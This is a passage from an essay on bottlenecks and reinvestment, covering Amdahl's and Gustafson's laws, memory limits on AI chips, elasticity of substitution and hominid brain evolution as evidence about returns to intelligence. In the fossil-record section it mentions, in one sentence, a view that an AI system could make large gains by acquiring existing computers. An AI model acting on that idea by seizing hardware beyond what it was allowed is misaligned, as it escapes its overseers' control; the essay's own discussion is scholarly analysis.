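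Amdahl's law is less strict than the law of the minimum. The parts of the job run one after another and their times add up, so shortening any part shortens the job at least slightly. If the parts could all run at once, the job would take as long as its slowest part, and speeding up any other part would not shorten it. Before calling a step a bottleneck, it therefore helps to know whether the steps run in sequence or at the same time.

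### Larger jobs on faster machines

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same. John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people with faster computers usually run a bigger job in about the same time, rather than the old job in less time. His group reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 for these bigger jobs on a machine with 1,024 processors.

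Suppose the 100-minute job is a weather simulation that divides the atmosphere into cells. Setting it up takes 5 minutes and calculating the cells takes 95. If the set-up time doesn't depend on the number of cells, 100 processors can calculate 100 times as many cells in the same 100 minutes. Gustafson's formula gives a factor of 95 because it counts the set-up as part of the work. The set-up is like heating the household's grill, which takes the same effort for one hot dog or fifty.

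If the set-up time instead grows in proportion to the number of cells, 100 processors can process only 16.8 times as many cells in 100 minutes. This matches Amdahl's figure for the smaller job, so enlarging the job does not increase the speedup. If the set-up time grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of cells, they can process about 63 times as many.

Gustafson's reply thus succeeds when the part that can't speed up grows more slowly than the rest of the job and the larger job is worth doing. A forecaster may want a finer map, but a more detailed calculation that takes just as long doesn't help a driver who needs a car to brake. These two conditions match Yudkowsky's two reasons why a brain might not spend freed neurons on more thinking.

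### The memory wall

A processor's speed doesn't help while it waits for data. William Wulf and Sally McKee, in *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1995), pointed out that processor and memory chip speeds were both growing exponentially, but processor speed was growing at a much higher rate. Computers make up for some of the gap by keeping recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. If the cache supplies a fraction h of requests in one processor cycle, and main memory supplies the rest in m cycles, an average request takes h + (1 − h)m cycles.

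Wulf and McKee assumed that every fifth instruction needs data from memory. Once an average request takes longer than running five instructions, memory alone determines the program's speed, so a faster processor makes no difference. If each instruction takes one cycle and the cache supplies 99% of requests, the program reaches this limit when a trip to main memory takes about 401 cycles, even though only 1% of requests need one.

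The law of the minimum also applies to AI chips. *MLSYSIM (2026)*, a model of machine-learning hardware, calculates the time for a step as the time to do the arithmetic or the time to fetch the data, whichever is longer. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so memory limits any task with fewer than about 295 operations per byte. Above that number, which *XQuant (2025)* calls the chip's ridge point, arithmetic is the limit.

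Most text generation is far below the ridge point. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip running a standard model reads all the numbers the model learned in training and performs about two operations with each. If the model has 30 billion of these numbers, stored at two bytes each, an H100 needs about 18 milliseconds to read them and 0.06 milliseconds for the arithmetic. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, a chip with infinitely fast arithmetic would still take 18 milliseconds, while one with 10% faster memory would take about 16.

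These times are calculated from the chip's specifications, not measured. *DABench-LLM (2026)* measured three less common kinds of AI chip running language models. Two of them, the RDU and the IPU, were limited by memory. The third, the WSE, is a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer that keeps its memory on the wafer, and arithmetic remained its limiting input. Designers can therefore move the memory wall if they are willing to pay for a different layout.

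A cheaper way to ease this limit is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each number once and uses it for, say, 100 people's tokens. The arithmetic then takes 6 milliseconds instead of 0.06, but the chip can still do it during the 18 milliseconds it spends reading, so 100 tokens take as long as one. However, the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's earlier text. According to *XQuant*, generation still involves few operations per byte for most numbers of users and lengths of text.

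The limiting input can change within a single request. When a model reads a user's question, it processes many tokens together and is usually limited by arithmetic, whereas when it writes the answer it is usually limited by memory. For the Qwen3 models, *FengHuang (2025)* found that writing needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the question. A company that mostly summarizes long documents in a sentence might benefit from faster arithmetic, while one that produces long answers to short questions would do better with faster memory.

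*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of the field, concludes that memory still limits performance more than arithmetic does. Chip designers know about this imbalance, and Bloom and his colleagues' argument implies that they should have spent more on memory until it disappeared. One reason it persists is that fast memory scales poorly. It has to sit very close to the processor, and the review notes that shortages of the memory and of the capacity to package it with processors have repeatedly restricted production. The next generation of this memory, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits.

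The other reason is that users took on larger jobs, as in Gustafson's reply, but the limiting part of the work grew faster than the rest. The larger jobs came from reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are generated tokens, and generating tokens is the part that is limited by memory.

### The add-a-little test

Farmers and engineers can both identify a limiting input by adding a little of one input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether output changes. A farmer can fertilize one strip of a field, and an engineer can raise a processor's clock speed without changing the memory. The results above suggest that this test should be used with some care.

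Testing inputs one at a time can miss those that work only in combination. In the 114 experiments with simultaneous co-limitation, nitrogen and phosphorus each seemed useless until researchers added both. Fay and colleagues therefore call a trial with every combination of nutrients the definitive test.

The measured effect of a nutrient also depends on the size of the dose. In the invented grain field, the first 20 kg of nitrogen produces the whole extra tonne and the next 20 kg produces nothing. Someone who tried only the 40 kg dose would underestimate the yield from each of the first 20 kg by half. The Nutrient Network uses 10 grams of each nutrient per square metre a year, many times the 0.4 to 1.5 grams that arrive from the air on average, so its trials are a better guide to the effect of heavy fertilization than to the effect of one more gram.

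Some responses take years to appear. In the 42-site trial, the effects of phosphorus and potassium were smaller and came later than those of nitrogen. On the Texas prairie, fertilizer had weak and inconsistent effects in the first four years, when dead vegetation covered the ground. Clear effects appeared after the researchers began removing the dead vegetation every winter. It may have been limiting growth in the early years, although other conditions also changed between the two periods.

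The most important choice in a test of reinvestment is what to hold fixed. One spare bun gives the household no extra meals, but free buns gave it up to 10% more because they freed labour for hot dogs. A test of whether savings can buy more output should therefore hold the total budget fixed, rather than the other inputs, and allow enough time for spending to shift between inputs.

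## How far one input can replace another

Free buns could help Yudkowsky's household in two ways. It could put more bread and less meat in each meal, or use the labour it saves to make more hot dogs. His example blocks the first by requiring a whole hot dog in every meal, and the second by making each hot dog take more labour than the last. A bottleneck argument needs both conditions, because free buns would lead to more meals if the household would eat buns plain or if every hot dog took the same amount of labour.

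An input is a bottleneck only if it is hard to replace and its supply is hard to expand. It is easy to show one of these and assume the other. Every car needs an engine, but engines aren't a bottleneck if factories can make more of them at the same cost. A famous vineyard can't expand, but this doesn't limit how much wine people drink, because they can buy wine from elsewhere.

### The elasticity of substitution

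The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much people change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes. If hot dogs become 1% more expensive relative to buns and cooks respond by using 0.5% more buns per hot dog, σ is 0.5. If cooks keep the proportions the same whatever the price, σ is 0.

Economists often assume that σ is the same for every combination of inputs, which gives the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs with equal weights, in amounts A and B, output is

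Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, r is −1, so the function averages 1/A and 1/B and then takes the reciprocal. If A and B are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A cuts 1/A to ½ and the average to ¾, so output rises to 4/3. As A grows without limit, 1/A approaches zero, but 1/B is still 1, so the average approaches ½ and output approaches 2.

The formula doesn't work directly at σ = 1, where r is 0, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches √(AB), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of A and B. Economists call that case fixed proportions, or the Leontief function after Wassily Leontief, and it describes both the household's meals and the law of the minimum. The table gives output when one input increases and the other stays at 1.

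| σ | 10% more of one input | Twice as much | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.044 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.049 | 1.40 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.41 | No limit |

At σ = 1 both inputs are essential, since √(AB) is zero if either is missing. But as long as there is some of each, adding more of either one can raise output without limit. Showing that a process can't do without an input therefore doesn't show that the input caps output. It does so only if σ is below 1.

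The cap also depends on the cost share s of the input that becomes unlimited. If the other input is fixed, output can rise at most by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same limit as in Amdahl's law.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3 between tasks in American production. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the substitution between capital and labour, and treat these as upper bounds for σ between tasks, because firms can also hand whole tasks from workers to machines. The possible gain in output varies widely within this range. When two inputs start with equal cost shares, an unlimited supply of one multiplies output by at most 1.35 if σ is 0.3, and by about 5 if σ is 0.7. If the unlimited input started with 90% of the cost, the limits would be 2.7 and 215.

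These caps assume that nobody can make more of the scarce input. Yudkowsky's household can make more hot dogs, but each extra one takes more effort than the last. Suppose its meals follow the function with σ = 0.5, so that nine hot dogs and nine buns still make nine meals but extra buns can partly replace hot dogs. If the household can use fractions of each food, it gets the most meals from its 54 units of effort by making about 7.6 hot dogs and 21.5 buns, which give 11.2 meals. Once buns take no effort, it puts all its effort into hot dogs and makes 9.9, enough for 19.8 meals. Output rises by 77%, compared with 10% under fixed proportions, although hot dogs are equally hard to make in both cases.

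### Why each improvement matters less than the last

When σ is below 1 and an input becomes more plentiful, its price falls by a larger factor than its use grows, so its share of costs shrinks. The table shows this for σ = 0.5, with the other input fixed at 1 and each input priced at what one more unit of it would add to output.

| Amount of the cheap input | Output | Its cost share | Gain in output from the next doubling |
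|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 6% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 3% |

The first doubling cuts the input's price by 56%, so total spending on it falls by 11% even though people use twice as much. Output responds to an input roughly in proportion to that input's share of costs, so the second doubling raises output by less than the first. An engineer who doubled the supply of the cheap input every year would see output grow by less each year.

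Computers are Jones and Tonetti's main example. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power kept growing enormously. Jones and Tonetti write that a σ below 1 predicts exactly this. The fall since 2000 fits, but the earlier rise doesn't, because computers were getting cheaper then too. Businesses were probably finding new uses for them, which a fixed production function leaves out.

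Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This comparison is weaker evidence of a cap than it sounds, because even with no cap (σ = 1) and a constant 3% share for computers, 100 million times as much computing power would raise output by only 74%.

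### Hulten's theorem and large changes

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the cost-share rule for small changes to a single process has a counterpart for a whole economy. If one producer in an efficient economy becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 1% times that producer's sales as a fraction of GDP, however complicated the supply chains are. This is because people already use each resource where it is worth most, so shifting a little of it elsewhere makes almost no difference, and the price of a good already reflects what a bit more of it would add.

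Hulten's theorem uses the sales of a firm or industry relative to GDP to calculate how a change in its productivity affects total output. The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because a large change alters these shares. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) begins by comparing Walmart and the electricity industry, which each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. By the theorem, a 1% drop in productivity at either would reduce output by about 0.04%. But losing most of the country's electricity would surely do far more damage than losing most of Walmart.

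Baqaee and Farhi add a correction for this, which amounts to averaging the shares before and after the change. For example, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as supply fell and buyers couldn't easily do without it (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*). The average is about 5%, or two and a half times the starting share. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the correction raises the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

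For complements, the correction makes losses larger and gains smaller. With two equal inputs and a σ of 0.5, halving one input cuts output by 33%, compared with 29% if its share were constant. Doubling it raises output by 33%, compared with 41% under a constant share. A large loss from a shortage of an input therefore does not imply an equally large gain from an abundance of it.

Baqaee and Farhi also show that moving workers between industries can partly take the place of substitution. If consumers want goods in fixed proportions, but workers can switch freely between making them, total output responds to productivity as though σ were 0.5. Krugman's economy of hot dogs and buns is an example. Doubling hot-dog productivity raises output by a third, and further increases can't raise it beyond twice its original level. Both figures match the values for σ = 0.5 in the first table. If workers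 couldn't change jobs, output wouldn't rise at all.

### Redesigning the recipe

The main objection to bottleneck arguments is that production methods can change. A cook who runs short of hot dogs tonight can't do much about it, but over a few years someone may invent a smaller sausage or a better vegetarian one. A process that seems to need inputs in fixed proportions from week to week may therefore have a much higher elasticity of substitution (σ) over decades.

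Energy provides good evidence for this. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied fossil fuels in the American economy between 1949 and 2009. From year to year, the share of output spent on energy closely followed its price, as happens when buyers can't easily use less. A σ of about 0.02 between energy and the other inputs fits this pattern. At that value, doubling the relative price of energy would reduce its use relative to the other inputs by only 1.4%.

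They then used this σ to estimate how efficiently the economy used energy. Efficiency rose by only 0.1% a year until the first oil shock in 1973, and by 2.54% a year afterwards. At that rate, a unit of energy did about two and a half times as much in 2009 as in 1973. In their model, energy's share of output settles at around 7% in the long run, but it would eventually reach 100% if technology didn't respond to the price of energy.

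Nobody measured efficiency directly, so these figures depend on the assumption that σ is close to zero in the short run. Part of the improvement could also reflect a shift from manufacturing to services that use less energy, although Hassler and his colleagues found a similar but smaller change within manufacturing. Progress in saving capital and labour slowed while the economy was getting better at saving energy, and the redesign seems to be why. Research devoted to getting around one bottleneck is not available for other improvements, so the overall gain is smaller than the change in energy use alone would suggest.

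Replacing one source of energy with another follows a similar pattern. Casey, Gao and Kruse-Andersen (2026), in *Some Macroeconomic Evidence on Substitution*, find that σ between clean and dirty energy in the United States is well below 1 in the short run and rises slowly to close to 1 in the long run. There is a cap only if σ is below 1, so with a long-run value this close to 1, there could be a cap or none.

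Factory electrification is a clearer case of a redesign that removed a bottleneck. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced only the steam engine, so they still had all the limitations of the shafts.

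Later factories gave each machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole transition to between 1880 and 1930. The change reduced the energy needed to drive the machinery, but he considers the increase in output from the same capital and labour more important. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. Cheap power, which hadn't been worth much to factories built around shafts, became much more valuable once the shafts were gone.

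But this took decades. The economist Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explains that the old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them. An owner who had already paid for a building and its shafts would compare the whole cost of a new factory with only the running costs of the old one. A bottleneck can therefore last long after someone has worked out how to remove it.

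Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that redesign has mattered across the whole economy. They ask what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of capital and labour) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from automating new tasks, and better machines doing the same tasks would have contributed little, as a bottleneck argument predicts. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a preliminary version of the paper, assumes a σ of 0.3, and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated.

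Redesign has been less successful in the parts of the economy where productivity grows slowly. If people want the products of slow and fast sectors together, the slow sectors take up a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy slows. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such shifts reduced American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by a total of 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. The drag persisted through those 66 years even though businesses had a strong incentive to rely less on the slow sectors.

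Some of those 20 points may have nothing to do with complements, because the calculation includes any change in shares, and people also tend to spend more on certain services as they get richer. A drag of 0.3 points a year also falls far short of stopping growth. Still, this is reasonable evidence that a bottleneck can persist despite decades of effort to get around it.

One possible reason for the difference is that factory owners needed shafts only to turn their machines, so any other way of turning them would do. In some services, the slow part is close to what the customer is paying for. Playing a concert twice as fast would save the musicians time, but the audience wouldn't consider it the same concert. Redesign is probably more promising when the limiting input is only a means to something else.

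### From small changes to very large ones

People who use σ to predict what happens when an input becomes very cheap usually have to estimate σ from a period when the input became only somewhat cheaper. In the first table, 10% more of one input raises output by 4.4% if σ is 0.2 and by 4.9% if σ is 1. That difference would be hard to detect in economic data. With an unlimited supply of the input, though, output would rise by 19% in the first case and without limit in the second.

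Cost shares are more revealing, so economists often rely on them. If two inputs start with equal shares, increasing one by 10% leaves its share at 50% when σ is 1, but reduces it to 48% when σ is 0.5 and to 41% when σ is 0.2. A good study can therefore distinguish these values, but it can't show that σ would stay the same if the input became a thousand times cheaper. Economists who use the constant-elasticity function assume a constant σ for convenience.

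There is good reason to think σ could fall. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, and software can take over 90 of them. As software gets cheaper, the company replaces people in more of those tasks, and anyone measuring σ would conclude that software is an excellent substitute for labour. Once it has replaced people in all 90, cheaper software does nothing to get the other ten done. The earlier data would not have shown this limit. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post about whether AI that can do remote work would greatly raise output, makes this argument more generally. It says that a single σ for the whole economy today can't show whether there is a bottleneck, because it averages over tasks that differ in how replaceable they are. The same problem affects any estimate for AI research based on years when cognitive labour was expensive.

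The average also depends on how broadly an input is defined. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, whereas firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If one bakery closes, its customers can go to another, but if every flour mill closes, no bakery can make bread. A σ estimated from competition between firms would greatly overstate how flexible the economy is when a whole industry falls behind.

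But σ could also be higher than the historical data suggest, because a large change gives people a reason to redesign that a small one doesn't. American energy efficiency barely improved from 1949 to 1973 because fuel was cheap enough that few people tried to improve it. Someone who studied only those years might have concluded that no improvement was possible.

A very large change could remove the limiting input altogether. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, objects to Jones and Tonetti's forecasts on these grounds. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks that only people can do limit output, severely so when σ is low. The post argues that σ stops mattering once those tasks no longer need people, so forecasters should focus on how soon general-purpose robots can do them. This is right about human labour if robots can do every task that people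 do. But robots still need materials, energy and somewhere to work, and σ would matter again if one of those became the limiting input.

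## What the growth of hominid brains shows

The brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) became much larger. If the neurons saved by better algorithms couldn't be used for more thinking, brains should have shrunk as their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky concludes that extra neurons must have been worth having for most of that time. His argument starts from how natural selection divides an animal's energy among its organs.

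### Equal returns in every organ

All of an animal's cells run on the same fuel, ATP, so energy that one organ doesn't use is available to the others. Suppose that giving each of a thousand animals one more unit of energy a day would add three surviving offspring in total if it went to the immune system, but only one if it went to the brain. Animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would then leave more descendants, and their traits would spread. Shifting more energy this way helps the immune system less and harms the brain more with each unit. The shift stops when the last unit adds the same number of offspring in either organ, as with a plant's roots and leaves. This equality applies only to the last unit, so losing one whole organ could still do more harm than losing another.

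Suppose the balance holds and a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Each unit of energy the brain uses now supports more thinking, which favours a larger brain. But a brain that still used 20% would already be doing more thinking than before, and additional thinking may be less useful or harder to add, which favours a smaller brain.

Yudkowsky's footnote about well-lit rooms also gives the example of a hunting animal that already outwits the average deer. Outwitting the deer by a wider margin gains the animal nothing, so a better algorithm leads to a smaller brain that does the same work. The hot dogs and buns illustrate the other possibility, that more thinking would be useful but extra neurons produce little of it.

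A larger brain raises fitness only if extra neurons produce more thinking and the extra thinking produces more descendants. The return on brain size is roughly the product of these two returns, so it is small if either one is small. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky infers from this that neither return was small while hominid brains were growing.

### The Jevons paradox

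In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. A rise in total spending on something that has become cheaper to use is now called the Jevons paradox. In Yudkowsky's example, if lamps need less electricity, people may light so many more rooms and streets that they spend more on lighting overall. He thinks that better algorithms led to larger hominid brains in a similar way.

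Greater efficiency doesn't always raise total spending. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use increases when the cost of each unit falls by 1%. Total spending rises if ε is above 1, because use then grows faster than the cost falls, and it falls if ε is below 1. The table applies this to the mutation, with energy in place of money. The mutation cuts the energy needed for thinking by 5%, and the table assumes that every unit of thinking takes the same energy.

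| ε | Extra thinking | Energy for the brain, as a share of the old budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 21.1% |

When ε is 0.5, the brain shrinks but still does more thinking, because the species reinvests about half of the energy it saves. A shrinking brain therefore doesn't prove that reinvestment has failed. Growth is a stricter test, because a brain grows only if the species reinvests all of the energy it saves and adds more from elsewhere.

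If extra thinking is harder to add, the saving allows less of it. If the resources required rise as the square of output (α = 2), the saving would allow 2.6% more thinking instead of 5.3%. The brain would then grow if thinking increased by more than 2.6%.

### Other reasons for a brain to grow

Yudkowsky attributes the larger brains to better algorithms, but a brain can also grow because food has become easier to get or because thinking has become more useful. A simple formula separates these causes. Let c be the energy needed for a unit of thinking, p the fitness an animal gives up by using a unit of energy, and v a measure of how valuable thinking is. An amount of thinking T is in balance when the value of the next unit, v × T^(−1/ε), equals its cost, p × c. This gives T = (v/pc)^ε, and multiplying by c gives the energy the brain uses:

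brain energy = (v/p)^ε × c^(1 − ε)

| Change | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes half the energy | × 0.71 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Energy costs half as much fitness | × 1.41 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Thinking is twice as valuable | × 1.41 | × 2 | × 4 |

Only the first row is about reinvesting a saving, and the brain grows in that row only if ε is above 1. In the other two rows it grows whatever ε is. If ε were 0.5, a species whose brain shrank with every improvement in its algorithms could still end up with a brain four times as large, provided the ratio of v to p rose enough. For example, if thinking came to take half the energy, the ratio would have to rise 32-fold.

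This mainly weakens Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms raised the return on brain size. That claim requires evidence that easier access to energy and more valuable thinking don't account for all of the growth. His conclusion that the extra neurons were worth their energy is fairly safe, because that has to be true in every case where the brain grows.

### The fossil record

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 estimates of skull capacity covering the last ten million years and looked for dates when the trend changed. Converted into percentages, their results show that brains grew by about 7% per million years until 2.1 million years ago, then by about 124% per million years until around 1.5 million years ago, and by about 55% per million years after that. These figures exclude two late species with small brains,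 *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, instead finds that brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, stopped growing for about 800,000 years, then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. If he is right, algorithms either didn't improve during the long pause or improved without making brains larger.

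Yudkowsky's argument is about competition between members of the same species, so it matters whether brains grew within species or only when a larger-brained species replaced a smaller-brained one. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) finds that most of the increase happened within species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages.

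Hominid bodies grew while the braincase tripled from about 450 to 1,350 millilitres, according to *Messing with the mind*. But *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds that brains also grew relative to bodies, at an accelerating rate. The brain's share of the energy budget must also have risen. According to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, humans and chimpanzees use very similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, although the human brain is about three times as large. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy.

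Yudkowsky uses the hominid record to argue against the claim that equal steps in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Getting from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to modern humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, though algorithms also improved over those five million years. This is a good reply to the most pessimistic models. He thinks it also favours models in which an AI system can make large gains by acquiring computers that already exist.

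He acknowledges that the record gives almost no numbers for the return on brain size. Brain size and algorithms changed together, so nobody can tell what a fourfold increase in size would have done with the old algorithms. He suspects it would not have done much, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection, and humans would have evolved in less time if size had been enough. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because childhood nutrition and disease could affect both.

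Size and algorithms may also have raised each other's value. Yudkowsky compares this to a million-dollar innovation that improves a company's processes by 1%. It would be a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more in a larger brain. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread and is half as likely to spread at all, so some improvements that succeeded in large brains might never have become established in small ones. Growth may have led to further growth this way, but we can't tell from skulls alone how much this effect contributed.

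The equal-returns argument also limits what past growth implies about the next improvement. If selection adds neurons until another one is barely worth its energy, brains stop growing at that point. A new improvement would lead to more growth only if ε were still above 1, and ε may change as a brain gets larger. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study that dates a slowdown in brain growth to about 300,000 years ago and attributes it to energy and climate.

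### A larger energy supply

The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, is the best-known account of how hominids got the energy for larger brains. Gut tissue needs about as much energy as brain tissue. Aiello and Wheeler argued that a better diet let hominids manage with smaller guts, which left energy for larger brains. The better diet may have come from hunting, cooking or, as *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* proposes, fermented food. In the formula above, such changes lower p, and brains grow even if their algorithms stay the same.

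Evidence from other mammals doesn't support a trade-off between brain and gut size. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller digestive tracts. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that they did find less fat in mammals with larger brains. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes a selection experiment with mice that also found no trade-off between brain and gut. But the mice ate the same diet throughout, so the experiment couldn't test whether better food makes a smaller gut possible.

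These results are evidence against one source of the energy, but hominids could have obtained it in other ways. They may have eaten more, or, as DeSilva and colleagues note, shared food and helped raise each other's young. The broader idea that energy limits brain size has some support. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* finds smaller brains in two groups of rodents at high elevations, where oxygen and food are harder to get.

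If hominids got more food partly because they had become better at thinking, the energy explanation also involves reinvestment. Suppose a larger brain uses an extra 20 calories a day and lets its owner find 25 more. The extra food supports the larger brain even if the brain becomes no more efficient. Stone tools and controlled fire could have worked this way, since both took some thought and both improved the diet. Hominids would then have reinvested energy their brains helped them obtain, rather than energy their brains saved, and this could have continued even with ε below 1.

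### Competition and culture

Larger brains may also have helped hominids deal with each other. The social brain hypothesis holds that keeping track of allies and rivals becomes harder as groups grow, which favours larger brains. In monkeys and apes, species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* reviews this evidence and several objections, including that solitary animals also learn from others and that some differences in brain size may be unrelated to social life.

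If the hypothesis is right, it explains why hominids didn't stop at being clever enough to outwit deer. Rivals of the same species get cleverer too, while deer stay about as clever as they were, so further thinking remains useful. The hypothesis also makes brain growth a less reliable sign of greater output. Suppose everyone in a group evolves a larger brain and the same individuals still win most contests. Each hominid needs the larger brain to keep up, yet the group may be no better at finding food. Yudkowsky measures returns in fitness, which depends on doing better than others, but the question about reinvestment is whether a mind can do more in total.

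Culture could also have raised the value of thinking. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update in the same time. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. These assumptions are rough, and an update in a brain isn't clearly comparable to a generation of selection, but the gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

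On this account, passing on knowledge was the limiting input. Pope writes that improvements in the brain "didn't matter much" until culture allowed learning to accumulate. Once it did, the same brain became far more useful. The gap between humans and chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to what extra neurons can do, as in the argument about language and writing that Yudkowsky considers.

If Pope means that better brains "didn't matter much" to individual hominids, his account can't explain the whole record. Hominid brains were already growing two million years ago, and the extra neurons kept using a lot of energy, so they must already have had some benefit. He may mean only that better brains did little for what the species as a whole could achieve. A chart in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* shows stone tools becoming more complex as brains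 grew, from 3.2 million to 10,000 years ago, so culture could also have raised the value of brains gradually.

Pope disputes the idea that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead just because humans did. He argues that AI developers haven't left a similar bottleneck in place, so human evolution is no guide to how fast AI will improve. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research.

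### The charge of circularity

When Yudkowsky published the report, a reader objected in the online discussion that part of this reasoning, in a footnote about recent history, was circular. There, Yudkowsky considers it plausible that the fitness returns on thinking have levelled off, so that better algorithms now make brains smaller. If so, he writes, the returns on thinking or on brain size must be lower than they used to be. The reader argued that this follows only if we define fitness in terms of brain size, because nobody has an independent measurement of fitness.

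The argument isn't strictly circular, because equal returns is a separate premise with its own support. Economists reason in much the same way when they infer from a purchase that the buyer thought the item was worth its price. But the objection does point to a weakness. No trend in skull size could count against the argument, because growth would imply that returns were high and shrinkage would imply that they fell.

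A test has to measure how much a larger brain benefits an animal without inferring this from brain size. The rodents at high elevations are a step towards this, because researchers know independently that energy is scarcer there. Changing brain size and seeing what happens to the animals is more direct.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes the method. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first. They then compared the weight of the parents' brains with the weight expected for fish of that length, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains for their length. Each group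 produced one large-brained line and one small-brained line.

The lines quickly diverged in relative brain size. The difference was 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and 13.6% in the fourth, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports a 15.4% difference by the fifth generation, but only an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. Brain size is therefore an imperfect measure of how many neurons an animal has.

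The larger brains improved some kinds of learning. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues report that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task, and defend their interpretation of this result against two critics, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (2014), large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males did. But brain size did not predict how the fish learned in a test where 96 females had to keep relearning which choice was correct. We would expect extra neurons to help with only some tasks if different parts of the brain limit different kinds of thinking.

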